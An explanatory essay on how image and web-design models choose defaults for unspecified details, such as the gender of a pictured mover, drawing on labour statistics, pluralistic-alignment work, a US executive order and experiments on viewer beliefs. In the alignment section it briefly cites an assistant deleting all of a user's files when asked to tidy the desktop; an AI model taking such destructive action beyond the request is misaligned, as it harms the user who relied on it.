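The best argument for using labour statistics as the default is that anyone can check them. The developer doesn't have to decide how society should look, and people who see many of the images get a roughly correct idea of who does each job. Image models have often missed this target by a wide margin. Smith and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Naik and Nushi, in which the images came within 5% of US workforce figures for only 8 of 43 occupations.

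The statistics have gaps. The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes no percentages for occupations with fewer than 50,000 workers, such as locksmiths and commercial divers. Its figures for refuse collectors are 67.8% White, 24.2% Black, 4.4% Asian and 33.1% Hispanic. These add up to more than 100% because Hispanic people can be of any race. The table also doesn't show how many of the Black collectors are women, so a developer who wants to match both race and sex has to guess how they combine.

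A deeper objection to matching current statistics is that they partly reflect past exclusion. In 2025, 7.0% of US aircraft pilots and flight engineers were women and 1.6% were Black. Large US airlines hired almost no Black pilots before the mid-1960s and almost no women as pilots before the 1970s. A model that matched today's figures would draw a Black pilot about once in 63 pictures, reproducing the effects of old hiring practices even though imaginary pilots were never subject to them.

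People who favor matching images to real-world statistics can reply that 1.6% is the true figure whatever caused it, and that balanced pictures could hide a real imbalance. That is a good reason to follow the statistics in a news illustration about airline staffing, but a weaker one in a children's book, which readers are unlikely to take as evidence about the workforce.

### Using the user's country or context

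A developer could use statistics for the user's own country, since US statistics have no special authority for a user in Nairobi or Oslo. The pictures would then reflect the society that most of their viewers know. OpenAI has said that tailoring pictures to the user's location is a long-term aim.

However, a user's location is only a rough guide to what the picture is about. Someone in Oslo may be making a poster for a campaign in Kenya.

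A model can also be wrong about a country. In the example from Shin and colleagues, models gave a retail chain's website a minimalist layout and justified it as a Japanese preference. Like many generated pages, it had a lot of white space, a plain sans-serif typeface and a large opening image. One example doesn't show how often such mistakes happen, but it does show that a global default can pass for local adaptation, especially if the user doesn't know the country well.

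### Equal shares and historical scenes

A default of equal shares requires no labour statistics, gives every group the same visibility, and doesn't carry past exclusion into new pictures. If women appeared in half of the pictures of invented, present-day refuse collectors, it would be hard to say what was false about them.

Historical scenes are the clearest case against this target. All 56 signers of the US Declaration of Independence were white men, so a picture showing 28 of them as women would be wrong. Google's Gemini app made this kind of mistake in 2024.

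A developer can avoid the simplest cases by applying equal shares only to attributes that the request leaves open. If a prompt names a specific event, the participants are already fixed, even if the prompt doesn't list them. Unnamed people in historical settings are harder to handle. Black soldiers served in the US Army in 1944, mostly in segregated units. A racially mixed platoon would therefore usually be wrong, but so would a hundred pictures of the army with only white soldiers. A model that matched the army's overall racial makeup could still put the wrong soldiers together in a single picture.

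Equal shares also depend on how the developer divides people into groups. Men appear in 50% of pictures if there are two gender categories and 33% if there are three. Nizam and Davis, for example, use six skin types when they have no better data, so each type gets about 16.7%.

### Showing the widest variety

A developer could instead try to make each set of pictures as varied as the prompt allows. Pictures of a refuse collector would then vary in age, weather, vehicle and camera angle as well as gender. Hutchinson and colleagues favoured a varied set because users can see several readings of their request and choose one.

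Two genders, three age groups, five ethnic groups and four settings, however, make 120 combinations. A set of four pictures shows only about 3% of them, so someone still has to decide which differences matter most.

Variety also gives rare cases as much space as common ones. A user who wants an ordinary picture for a recycling leaflet might get a collector in a blizzard, one at a carnival and one aged 85. Limiting the set to plausible pictures would help, but deciding what is plausible again requires a judgement about what is normal. Products that return only one picture also can't offer a varied set.

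### Guessing what this user wants

The user usually has a purpose in mind, and a default that serves it saves time. If someone has spent an hour writing a story about Rosa, a woman who collects refuse, and then asks for "a picture of the refuse collector", the image should show Rosa. The conversation has already established who the refuse collector is, so the proportion of refuse collectors who are women should not affect the result.

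When the product doesn't know what a user prefers, it has to guess from what most people want. Suppose 60% of users would prefer a picture of a man and 40% a picture of a woman, but the developer can't tell which users are which. Showing a man every time satisfies 60% of users. Showing a man 60% of the time, at random, satisfies only 52% (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). A developer trying to satisfy as many users as possible would therefore show only men.

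Using more personal data can improve a model's guess about what the user wants, but it can also introduce stereotypes about the user, as with the websites whose colours changed with the owner's name and age. Even a perfect guess would not account for what other people who see the picture want.

A wrong guess matters less if the user can easily change it. Smith and colleagues describe a notion of fairness called performance parity, which requires a model to work equally well for all groups. A model could meet this requirement with any default, as long as it fulfilled requests equally well for every group. The default would then matter less for users who know what they want, but parity wouldn't help those who never think to ask for something different.

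### Asking before generating

A product could also let the user choose. Shin and colleagues propose "productive friction", pauses that make people think about choices they would otherwise leave to the model. Their main example is a website for a café in São Paulo. Before writing any code, the tool would ask what atmosphere the owner wants and show several mood boards, such as colourful patterns, the city's architectural history or a more traditional, idyllic style.

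They suggest similar pauses at other points. A company's tool could compare a draft with the company's existing design and ask whether a difference, such as rounded corners where the brand uses sharp ones, is intentional. Another tool could put a menu of named styles next to its "Generate" button.

When Shin and colleagues tried six website-building tools, only Replit asked for more detail, and only if the prompt was too short. The others either generated a page immediately or announced a plan first. The researchers argue that this speed encourages people to accept the first plausible design. They base the argument on 13 academic papers and 50 blog posts, forum threads and similar sources, and they haven't tested their proposal with users.

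Questions take time and effort. Suppose it takes 10 seconds to answer one and 60 seconds to notice a wrong choice, ask for a correction and wait for the new version. A question then saves time on average only if the default would be wrong more than one time in six. That is probably true of the colour of a shop's brand but not of the weather behind a refuse collector. Asking about eight attributes that the prompt leaves open would take 80 seconds, longer than a correction, and many people would give up or click through without reading.

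This calculation assumes that users notice when a default is wrong, but they may not. In Entezami and Endres's study, everyone who didn't mention colour kept the blue and white that ChatGPT chose. They may have liked those colours or never considered others. The calculation also leaves out harm to other people, so it probably undervalues questions about how a picture represents a group.

Choosing from alternatives takes users less effort than answering questions, because people can often recognise what they want before they can describe it. But generating alternatives takes more computing, and the product still has to select which ones to show. That selection can also rely on stereotypes, as colourful patterns for a Brazilian café come close to doing. A café owner who saw only the three suggested styles would have more choice than before, but still within limits set by someone else.

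A reasonable compromise is to ask one or two questions when the prompt gives little guidance and the answers would change the result a lot, and to show a few alternatives otherwise. Whether people would tolerate even this has yet to be tested.

### Does pluralistic alignment settle the choice?

Researchers on language models face a similar problem when people disagree about the right answer to a question. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, define three ways in which a model could reflect such disagreement:

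- **Overton pluralism** means giving the whole range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of political ideas that the public finds acceptable.
- **Steerable pluralism** means faithfully following a perspective that the user specifies.
- **Distributional pluralism** means giving each answer as often as a chosen population would.

The definition of distributional pluralism can be written as

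p(model gives answer | question) ≈ p(member of the population gives answer | question)

Sorensen and colleagues work mainly with text but say that their definitions extend to other outputs. For images, Overton pluralism resembles showing a varied set of pictures within reasonable limits, and steerable pluralism resembles fulfilling requests that go against the default.

Distributional pluralism differs from matching labour statistics because it concerns the answers people give rather than the jobs they do. Suppose 98% of Americans in a survey described a refuse collector as a man. Distributional pluralism would then require 98% men, although men make up 87% of refuse collectors. A model that faithfully represents a population's answers will therefore repeat any exaggerated stereotypes in them.

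Sorensen and colleagues recognise a version of this problem in distributionally pluralistic models, which give common answers more often even if those answers are harmful, though a limit on what counts as reasonable might help. They also ask whose answers a general-purpose model should match, and point out that for many open-ended questions nobody has collected answers.

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) shows why the choice of population matters. Suppose two equally large groups answer a yes-or-no question, and 80% of one group say yes but only 20% of the other do. A model that swaps the two percentages still gets the overall average of 50% right, but it is off by 60 percentage points for each group. In OpenAI's figures for GPT-4o, the overall gender split looked more balanced than the results for single prompts, which pointed to a similar problem.

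Wu and Bodhwani therefore ask researchers to state both the kind of pluralism they want and the people whose judgements define success, such as a whole population, a country or a subgroup. Only 29 of the 70 works they reviewed met their criteria for doing both. They treat personalisation separately, because predicting one person's preferences correctly doesn't show that a model represents a population.

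Pluralism makes the disagreement about defaults more precise but doesn't settle it. A developer who adopts distributional pluralism still has to choose which population the outputs should reflect, and one who adopts Overton pluralism has to decide which outputs are reasonable.

### Declaring the target

Nizam and Davis decline to name a correct target and leave the choice to the user. In their system, a user can select equal shares, figures for a country or the world, or a distribution of their own. A language model looks up the figures, gives its sources and rates its confidence. The system then adds groups to the prompts in the chosen proportions and records the target so that others can compare it with the pictures.

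The researchers tested the system on 36 prompts with four older image models, and the skin tones in the pictures shifted in the intended direction. The match is harder to judge when the target comes from labour statistics, because those use racial categories and the researchers measured skin tone.

This system still needs a default for users who don't choose one. In the experiments, it used global statistics where it could find them and equal shares of six skin types where it couldn't, as for "a smiling person". If a user asks for "demographically neutral" pictures, the system uses equal shares unless the user changes that setting, so the meaning of "neutral" also depends on a chosen default.

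The researchers measure a model's error by squaring the difference between each group's share of the pictures and its target share, then adding up the squares. For gender, a model that draws only male refuse collectors has an error of 0.034 against the US statistics (0.13² + 0.13²) and an error of 0.5, about 15 times as large, against equal shares (0.5² + 0.5²).

A declared target needs a tolerance before it can serve as a pass mark. Smith and colleagues distinguish between naming an ideal and limiting how far a model may depart from it, and they find that most studies only name the ideal. With a target of 87% men and a tolerance of 5 percentage points, for example, any share of men from 82% to 92% would pass.

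The objections to each target suggest that no single one suits every request. A picture of a historical event should follow the known facts about who was there, while labour statistics suit a picture meant to inform people about a workforce. For an advertisement or a shop's website, the owner's intentions matter most, which favours asking the owner. The hardest case is a casual request for one picture of an invented person, where equal shares and statistics are both reasonable targets. In that case, a developer can at least publish the target it uses and let users change it.

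### The US order on "woke AI"

Governments can also take a position. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order that President Trump signed on 23 July 2025, limits which language models federal agencies may buy. It calls diversity, equity and inclusion a destructive ideology that includes "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs". Its example is a model that changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings in pictures.

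The order's "truth-seeking" principle requires models to be truthful about factual matters and to prioritise historical accuracy. Its "ideological neutrality" principle forbids developers to intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's outputs, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Vendors can meet the requirement to be transparent about such judgements by disclosing documents such as the system prompt, without revealing the model's weights.

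The order is clear about how to depict the Founding Fathers but sets no target for refuse collectors. Its neutrality rule covers only intentional judgements, so read literally, it wouldn't apply to a model that draws only men because of its training data. It might apply to a developer who deliberately raises the share of women to 50%, though one who raised it to 13% could defend the change as accurate. The order therefore seems more lenient toward an unplanned skew than a planned correction, even though the skew may be further from the facts.

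It's also unclear how far the order applies to image models. It defines a large language model as one that produces "natural-language responses", even though its main example involves pictures. It leaves the government's Office of Management and Budget to list factors that agencies should consider before applying the principles to other kinds of AI.

Agencies are now putting the policy into practice. The budget office has turned the principles into purchasing guidance, according to the Taiwanese news report *川普政府打擊「覺醒AI」偏見 科技業質疑監管可行性* (商傳媒, 2026). The General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, worked on contract terms based on the principles. It issued its AI clause about a week before 6 October 2026, according to Will (2026) in *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*. Some commenters on earlier drafts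 were relieved but still worried about how the clause would work. Later that month, a Pentagon memo gave acquisition officials guidance on both principles, according to Harper (2026) in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*.

Critics object to both the policy's purpose and its practicality. *Trump's executive orders politicize AI*, from the think tank Brookings, argues that the order reverses the approach of President Biden, whose own order warned that AI had reproduced and intensified inequalities. It also asks whether the new policy invites discrimination.

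The Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle, told the General Services Administration that the draft contract terms were vague and hard to implement. It argued that language models give probabilistic answers and can't be perfectly accurate, and asked for a standard of "commercially reasonable efforts" instead. The same difficulty applies to defaults, because a vendor can't promise that any one picture of a refuse collector will be neutral. It could promise a rate across many pictures, but only if the contract named a target and a tolerance.

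## What defaults do to the people who see and use them

A skewed default could cause two kinds of harm. Representational harm comes from depicting a social group unfairly or leaving it out, which can affect what people believe about its members and how they treat them. Sim, Brigham and colleagues use roughly this definition in *Biased AI Outputs Can Impact Humans' Implicit Bias*. Allocative harm comes from distributing jobs, money or services unfairly.

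In *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*, AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki (2024) used the image model SDXL to generate 10,000 pictures of a "terrorist". Their classifier labelled none of the people as White and most often labelled them as Middle Eastern. Any direct harm from such pictures is representational, because nobody loses a job or a loan through them. The harm would be allocative if an employer used ChatGPT to rank applicants and it favoured older men's résumés, as it did in research covered by Scimex's *AI picks up gender and age stereotypes found online*.

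Some claims of representational harm are moral. Someone can hold that linking an ethnic group with terrorism is insulting, whatever viewers come to believe, and no experiment could refute that. Other claims predict an effect on viewers, which researchers can test. AlDahoul and colleagues warn, for instance, that narrow depictions could lower people's self-esteem or discourage them from pursuing a career. They base it on older psychological research, because their own experiments measured only beliefs about groups.

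### Beliefs about the people shown

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, tested whether generated pictures change whom people take for a financial manager. The experiment had 100 participants, apparently in two equal groups, and three stages:

1. On each of 100 trials, participants saw photographs of a White, an Asian and a Black man and a White, an Asian and a Black woman. They clicked on the person most likely to be a financial manager.
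2. One group then looked at Stable Diffusion's pictures of financial managers, three at a time for 1.5 seconds. White men made up 85% of the pictures the model had generated. The other group looked at abstract patterns.
3. Both groups repeated the first task.

The share of choices that went to White men rose from 32.4% to 38.2% in the first group and fell from 28.4% to 27.3% in the other. The two changes differed by about 7 percentage points (95% interval: 1 to 13). This difference was a little under half a standard deviation, the typical spread between people (d = 0.46). A follow-up with a slightly different task gave similar results.

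The pictures moved participants' answers only about a ninth of the way toward the 85% in the model's output. Participants also knew they were looking at AI-generated pictures of financial managers and were asked the same question about financial managers right afterwards, so some may have guessed what the researchers were looking for.

AlDahoul and colleagues ran four preregistered experiments. In one, participants saw six pictures of people in a profession, such as accountants, and then estimated what percentage of that profession in the US are men. The pictures showed either all men or three men and three women. In the other experiments, participants estimated what share of a profession is White, how many Middle Eastern men have beards, and how many Middle Eastern women cover their heads.

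Compared with people who saw no pictures, those who saw the varied sets gave lower estimates in all four experiments, and those who saw the uniform sets gave higher estimates in all but the one that asked about White people. Attributing the pictures to AI rather than to an artist made no significant difference, so labelling pictures as AI-generated may not protect viewers.

The researchers describe the lower estimates as less biased, but only one person in each racially varied set of pictures was White, which could have pushed some estimates below the true figure.

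Pictures from a search engine have a similar effect. In *Online images amplify gender bias*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024) split 423 people in the US into three groups. People in one group each looked up 22 occupations in Google Images, and those in another looked for descriptions of occupations in Google News. A control group searched for unrelated things, such as apples. Participants then rated how strongly they associated each occupation with women or men, on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1. The image group's ratings were on average 0.06 higher than those of either other group.

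This is partly because text can leave gender out. But even when both the text and the picture indicated a gender, people who had found pictures gave stronger ratings than people who had found text (0.41 against 0.35). The study used ordinary web pictures, so it supports the general mechanism but shows nothing specific to AI.

In all these experiments, participants answered questions about the occupation or group they had just seen. The results are good evidence that pictures briefly influence such answers. Someone who has just looked at six bearded men may simply treat them as a sample when asked how common beards are.

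### Broader attitudes

A change in general attitudes would matter more, but the evidence for it is weaker. Sim and colleagues ran three studies with 1,881 participants, who believed they were testing a new image generator. Participants chose 12 occupations from a menu, including physicist and nurse, and saw four pictures of each. The researchers controlled how many of the four showed women. A comparison group saw only objects, such as books and a DVD.

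Participants then took an implicit association test, in which they sorted words by pressing keys. People who associate brilliance with men tend to be faster when words for men and words for brilliance share a key. A score of 0 means no such difference, and a higher score means a stronger link between men and brilliance:

| Pictures of each occupation | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
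| None, only objects | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| None, test only | – | 0.18 | – |
| Four that fit the stereotype | 0.18 | – | – |
| Three that fit it and one that doesn't | 0.15 | – | – |
| Two women and two men | 0.22 | – | 0.17 |
| Four that contradict the stereotype | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

Stereotyped pictures didn't raise the score. The study was large enough that, for the fully stereotyped pictures, the 95% interval rules out an increase of more than about 0.16 standard deviations. Sim and colleagues suggest that participants already held the association, and that a few minutes of familiar pictures could hardly strengthen it.

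Pictures that contradicted the stereotype lowered the score in the first study (d = 0.29). In the second, the reduction was significant only in comparison with people who took the test without seeing any pictures (d = 0.21), and in the third it disappeared. Averaged across the three comparisons with the objects-only groups, the reduction was about 0.04 points, which is roughly a tenth of a standard deviation and not clearly different from zero. The paper's title therefore overstates its results. In the first study, the pictures also had no effect on participants' stated beliefs about gender and brilliance.

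These findings are compatible with those on financial managers because Glickman and Sharot asked about the occupation shown in the pictures, while Sim and colleagues measured an association that the pictures only implied.

Guilbeault and colleagues found a stronger implicit link between men and science in people who had searched for images than in the control group, and the difference was still there three days later. But the image group didn't differ significantly from people who had searched for text. The researchers call these implicit results suggestive, partly because the scores were less stable across their studies than participants' explicit ratings.

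People in these experiments saw the pictures for minutes, but most people see pictures online for years. Small effects could accumulate over that time or fade between exposures. In Sim and colleagues' first two studies, people who used image generators more often also expressed more sexist views, but this correlation doesn't show that the pictures caused those views.

### From pictures to decisions

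Representational harm can lead to allocative harm if pictures change people's beliefs and those beliefs change their decisions. Sim and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Vlasceanu and Amodio that supports this link for search engines. People who had seen more stereotyped search results for an occupation favoured men more in hiring decisions.

Advice from a language model can also change how people judge strangers. *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (Allan, Azcona and colleagues, 2025) describes four experiments with 782 participants. People chose character traits that fitted their first impressions of unfamiliar faces, first alone and then with recommendations that supposedly came from an AI.

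Recommendations that followed gender stereotypes made participants' choices more stereotyped than before. Recommendations that contradicted the stereotypes had less influence but still reversed the original bias. But participants received direct advice about what to choose, unlike someone who sees a picture of a financial manager. Participants may also have followed the advice without changing their minds.

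A default can spread without changing anyone's beliefs. If a tool offers four pictures of a nurse and three show women, a user who picks one at random to publish will pick a woman 75% of the time. In five preregistered experiments with 2,994 US adults, Gao, Xia and Zhong (2025) found that people were more likely to select stereotyped pictures when more of the options were stereotyped. According to the summary of *Stereotypes in Artificial Intelligence-Generated Content*, participants' existing biases also contributed. Making people aware of the stereotypes led some to correct their choice when the stereotype seemed harmful, but not when it seemed harmless.

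### Why people keep what they get

People often keep an option that someone else preselected for them. In a 2019 meta-analysis, Jachimowicz and others combined 58 studies of this effect, with 73,675 participants in total, and found an average effect size of d = 0.68. If people would otherwise split evenly between two options, an effect of that size means that about 77% take the preselected one. The results varied widely, and two studies found the opposite effect. In 2022, Maier and others found strong publication bias in a broader collection of research on "nudges", so the true average may be smaller.

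Psychologists usually give three reasons why people stick with defaults. Switching takes effort, people may read the default as a recommendation, and they may come to see it as something they already have.

All three could apply to a generated website. Its default colour should be harder to leave than a ticked box on a form, because the form shows the alternative and lets people switch in a second, while someone who gets a blue website has to imagine another colour, ask for it and wait. But shop owners probably care more about their website than most people care about a form, and they can see the result immediately. The average of 0.68 therefore can't predict how many people will keep a blue website.

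Direct evidence on generated designs is limited. In the nine sessions that Boussioux and colleagues recorded, students' requests shrank from substantial changes to small adjustments. Even visible faults that came up during a session often remained in the published site. The researchers argue that both faults and defaults remain because people accept a page without checking it closely.

People may also misjudge how much a system influences them. In another of Glickman and Sharot's experiments, 120 people estimated what share of moving dots was heading right and then saw an algorithm's answer. A biased algorithm made their later estimates more biased, and an accurate one made them more accurate. The two effects were about the same size, but participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more.

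Early habits can sometimes outlast the reasons for them. In a discussion of how people are adopting AI, the Behavioural Insights Team (2025) gives the example of the QWERTY keyboard, which has survived despite more efficient layouts. This is an analogy, though, and website styles are much easier to change than keyboards, as the apparent move from purple gradients to cream backgrounds suggests.

### One default in millions of works

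An illustrator who always draws movers as men affects perhaps a few hundred pictures. Other illustrators have other habits, so the public still sees some variety. If they all use the same image model and accept what it draws, its default replaces their separate habits.

Defaults could reach many people. Boussioux and colleagues report that Lovable had about eight million users by early 2026, who built or updated around 200,000 projects a day. A default that appeared in 10% of those projects would appear in 20,000 a day, though some of these would be updates to the same site. Glickman and Sharot cite an estimate that 15 billion AI-generated images are circulating online. Neither figure measures how many works carry a particular default or how many people see them.

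Theory gives a reason to expect individual and collective benefits to conflict. Boussioux and colleagues cite Kleinberg and Raghavan's work on "algorithmic monoculture", in which many people adopt the same algorithm because it serves each of them better, but the overall result gets worse. For example, a bakery owner may get a better website from an AI tool than from a template, even if the tool makes bakeries harder to tell apart.

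The evidence on variety is mixed. Boussioux and colleagues describe two studies of an online art platform. In the first, by Zhou and Lee, artists who adopted image generators produced more novel and more valuable work, but the average novelty of content across the platform fell. The second, later study found that creators who used AI contributed more novel work in total because they produced much more, although the average piece was less novel. A platform can therefore gain original works and still become more repetitive to browse.

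### Generated pictures as training data

Defaults could also grow stronger if developers train new models on pictures from older ones. Boussioux and colleagues cite Huang and Rust, who argue that this would make the models' output even more generic.

The size of the effect depends on how many generated pictures enter the training data and whether the model amplifies their skew. Suppose 70% of the original pictures of some occupation show men, and a model sharpens this to 84%, as in the earlier example with k = 2. Developers then replace part of the original data with the model's pictures, train a new model and repeat the process until the shares settle:

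| Generated pictures in the training data | Men in the training data | Men in the output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 84% |
| 10% | 72% | 86% |
| 50% | 83% | 96% |

If the model copied its data without amplification, the share would stay at 70% however many generated pictures developers added. A loop therefore needs both amplification and a high proportion of generated pictures in the training data to have much effect. Developers can also filter out or rebalance these pictures, and outsiders usually can't tell whether they do.

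In 2024, Shumailov and others showed that models trained repeatedly on earlier models' output gradually lose rare cases. Their experiment shows what can happen under controlled conditions, but not how much generated material commercial training sets contain.

Hintze and colleagues ran loops between pictures and captions without retraining the models, so their experiment is weaker evidence. They called the results "visual elevator music", according to Fortune's *Visual elevator music* (2026).

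Glickman and Sharot tested a loop between people and a trained model. Fifty people judged whether groups of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy on average. Half of the groups were sadder, but people chose "sad" 53% of the time. A neural network trained on their answers chose it 65% of the time. New participants, who saw the network's answer after giving their own, went from choosing "sad" 50% of the time to 56% on average, and reached 61% by the end. When people replaced the network, the bias didn't grow.

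The network amplified the bias because the human answers were inconsistent. When the researchers trained it on accurate labels with a skew of 3 percentage points, it reproduced that skew, but when they trained it on random labels with the same skew, its output was always "sad". As with the refuse collectors, a system rewarded for its best guess learns to give only the more common answer.

The researchers didn't train a second network on answers from people the first had influenced, so the "snowball effect" they describe is an extrapolation.

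### What typical designs are good for

Boussioux and colleagues cite research on cars by Landwehr and others, which found that people like typical designs more at first sight and that such designs can sell better. After repeated exposure, the advantage shifts to unusual designs. This difference may also matter for websites and apps. Most visitors to a wedding photographer's site probably come only a few times, so a familiar look could help. People who use a banking app every day might come to prefer something more distinctive.

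Familiar layouts probably make websites easier to use as well. Someone looking for a restaurant's opening hours will check the navigation menu at the top or the footer, because other restaurants' sites list them there. This is a good reason to keep a conventional layout, but it doesn't apply to every default. A purple button is no easier to find than an equally visible green one. A white coat helps viewers recognise a doctor in a picture, but the doctor's gender gives them no useful information about the job.

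Users who know what they want can often override a default, but that doesn't help people who see the pictures other users left unchanged.

Most people also don't seem to want exaggerated stereotypes. In their third study, Sim and colleagues asked participants to choose among five options for how image models should show women and men in different occupations. Accurate proportions were chosen by 44%, equal numbers by 32%, and 18% said it didn't matter. Only 4% wanted pictures that contradicted stereotypes, and 1.3% wanted existing differences exaggerated. Stable Diffusion XL exaggerated the difference for software developers. An automatic labeller identified women in 2% of its pictures of them, while women hold about 20% of those jobs in the US.

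## Alignment problem or quality issue

Suppose a developer finds that an image model draws every mover as a man. The developer could treat this as an alignment problem, like an assistant deleting files its user wanted to keep, or as a quality issue, like a badly drawn hand. People disagree about which it is, partly because they use the word "alignment" for at least four different things.

### Four meanings of "alignment"

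The prompt "a mover helping with relocation" shows how far apart these meanings are:

- Prompt match means that the picture shows what the prompt asked for. Any picture of a mover at work passes, whatever the person's gender.
- Following the user's intention also covers what the user meant but didn't write. Someone designing a leaflet for a removal firm run by women probably wants a woman in the picture.
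- Respecting the values of the people affected brings in everyone who sees the picture or belongs to a group it represents, including women who work as movers.
- Having no tendencies that persist against instruction means that the default gives way when the prompt asks for something else. A model that draws a man for "a woman mover" fails.

A model can follow instructions well and still have other problems. In tests by Dai and colleagues, GPT Image 2 followed prompts almost perfectly but still had strong defaults. A model that shows only young, thin people at an advertiser's request does what the user intended, but many viewers would object to the images.

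Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, draws finer distinctions and lists six things that an AI system could be aligned with. The last column applies them to a shop owner's request for a landing page:

| Target | What the system does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What the user tells it to do | Any working landing page |
| Expressed intentions | What the user means | A page that suits this shop and contains no invented prices |
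| Revealed preferences | What the user's behaviour suggests they prefer | A page like the ones the owner kept before |
| Informed preferences | What the user would want if rational and informed | No indigo, if the owner would avoid it after learning how common it is |
| Interests | What is objectively best for the user | A page that brings in customers |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines it | A page that also treats visitors and the people in its pictures fairly |

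When a prompt leaves a matter open, a critic can't use the instructions to show that the model's default is wrong, and has to appeal to one of the other five targets.

Revealed preferences are a poor choice for this purpose, because people often keep whatever colour they get. A system that learned from such behaviour would count the default as popular and produce more of it. Gabriel raises the related problem that people who have had few opportunities may come to want less, so their preferences can reflect entrenched discrimination.

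Gabriel favours principles based on values, partly because these can combine a user's directions with limits that protect other people. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) objects that this account of values is too vague to put into practice, and proposes a narrower definition in which values are criteria that people use in choosing and that aren't merely means to something else. A café owner who refuses to show only thin customers, even though such pictures sell, is probably expressing a value in this sense, while one who picks a green button because it gets more clicks isn't. Under this definition, most choices of button colour would not involve values.

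Whether a stereotyped picture is an alignment problem or a quality issue may depend on whose values count, because the user is often satisfied with it. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) points out that research has tended to focus on the instructions, intentions or preferences of a single operator. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) asks whether developers should consider only the user or also the preferences, goals and well-being of others.

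### What developers ask of their models

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith) describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. Claude should interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally" and respect standards users might never think to mention, such as keeping to the programming language they already use. For a landing page, readable text would be such a standard, but a purple gradient would hardly violate one unless the shop already had its own colours.

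Askell and Carlsmith also hold unrequested behaviour to a higher standard than requested behaviour. In their example, a financial adviser who puts a client's money into bad investments unprompted is more to blame than one who does so on the client's instructions. By the same reasoning, a model that draws only men without being asked would be more at fault than one that does so at the user's request. The comparison is imperfect, since losing a client's money is plainly harmful and drawing one male mover isn't.

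OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, covers underspecified instructions, especially when a model works on its own and has to fill in details, according to OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec*. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which announced a new version in October 2026, adds that models need to understand human intentions and values to handle situations their instructions don't address. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that care, one of the five values in the new version, includes attention to the circumstances of the people affected, so OpenAI's standard isn't limited to the user.

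OpenAI uses the word "default" differently from researchers who measure image models. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) described some defaults as behaviour that the company believed would help in many cases and that users or developers could override. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the new version keeps this arrangement. Users can explicitly override some principles, and context alone can override weaker guidelines. OpenAI chose these defaults and intended them to be overridable. As far as anyone knows, nobody chose Qwen-Image's default of drawing a man for "a mover", and the model still draws a man when asked for a woman.

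### The argument that defaults are alignment problems

People who work on AI often distinguish between what a system can do and what it tends to do, and associate alignment with the latter. The argument relies on this distinction:

1. The model makes choices that the user didn't make.
2. These choices follow frequencies in the training data, not anyone's considered values.
3. The model is able to choose otherwise.
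4. Therefore, the fault lies in what the model is disposed to do, not in what it can do.

One can object that a user who asks for "a mover" has left the gender to the model, as a customer leaves the camera angle to a photographer. Gabriel mentions the philosopher Michael Bratman's view that intentions are usually parts of incomplete plans whose details people can fill in later. On this view, a model that supplies the details completes the user's intention rather than departing from it.

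That seems right for the camera angle, but delegation has limits. The customer can look at the photographer's earlier work and expects to be asked what the picture is for. Users of an image model often don't realise they have left a choice open, particularly when a hidden rewriting step makes it for them. They also can't give permission on behalf of women who work as movers. The premise therefore holds, as long as "choice" just means settling something the user left open.

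Some defaults don't simply reflect how often things appear in the training data. OpenAI tuned DALL·E 3's prompt-rewriting step to describe more diverse people, so the mixed families in its pictures reflected a deliberate aim, however clumsily. Even without such tuning, a model's defaults depend on what people chose to photograph and which pictures raters liked.

But those people were deciding other things, as when a rater picks the prettier of two faces without considering how often doctors should be women. Gabriel argues more generally that what people do and believe can't by itself show what they ought to do, because they could be mistaken. AI therefore "cannot be made ethical just by learning from people's existing choices".

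This reply shows that nobody endorsed the default, but not that anyone would reject it. If a model happened to draw refuse collectors in the same proportions as the labour statistics, the largest group in Sim and colleagues' survey would presumably approve, even though nobody had aimed for it.

Whether a model can depart from a default depends on the default, and the evidence that it can is strongest for design elements, where the least is at stake. Anthropic calls Claude "highly steerable" and writes that models can often do more than they show by default, but its evidence concerns typefaces, backgrounds and other elements of design. In depictions of people, Qwen-Image fulfilled only about half of the contrary requests where its default was strongest, and nobody has yet separated the effect of the default from a lack of skill.

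A model that can produce any one picture may also be unable to produce a varied set. For example, a chatbot that writes prompts for an image model can write "a woman engineer", but it may be unable to mention a woman in 20% of its prompts when users ask for "an engineer", because language models are bad at choosing at random. The skew would then be partly a failure of ability.

Even if all three premises are true, they do not establish that a default is an alignment problem. A model that uses Inter when it could use another typeface has a disposition, and so does a model that overuses semicolons. Calling such a disposition an alignment problem also requires evidence, for each default, that it conflicts with what users intend or with what the people affected could accept.

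Developers don't always separate disposition from ability either. In its 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI listed "misaligned goals" as a risk category that included simple misunderstandings, such as deleting all of a user's files when asked to clean up the desktop, and it listed execution errors separately. The 2026 version has a single category for failures that originate with the model, though Mowshowitz would have preferred to keep the two separate. Under the new scheme, one could classify the male mover without deciding whether the model lacked the skill to draw a woman.

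### The argument that defaults are quality issues

A single picture of a mover has to show somebody, so showing a man can't be a fault in itself. The opposing argument starts from this point, but it doesn't explain why a thousand pictures should all show men. A defender might answer that each user sees only a few of them, but the developer is responsible for the model that makes all thousand.

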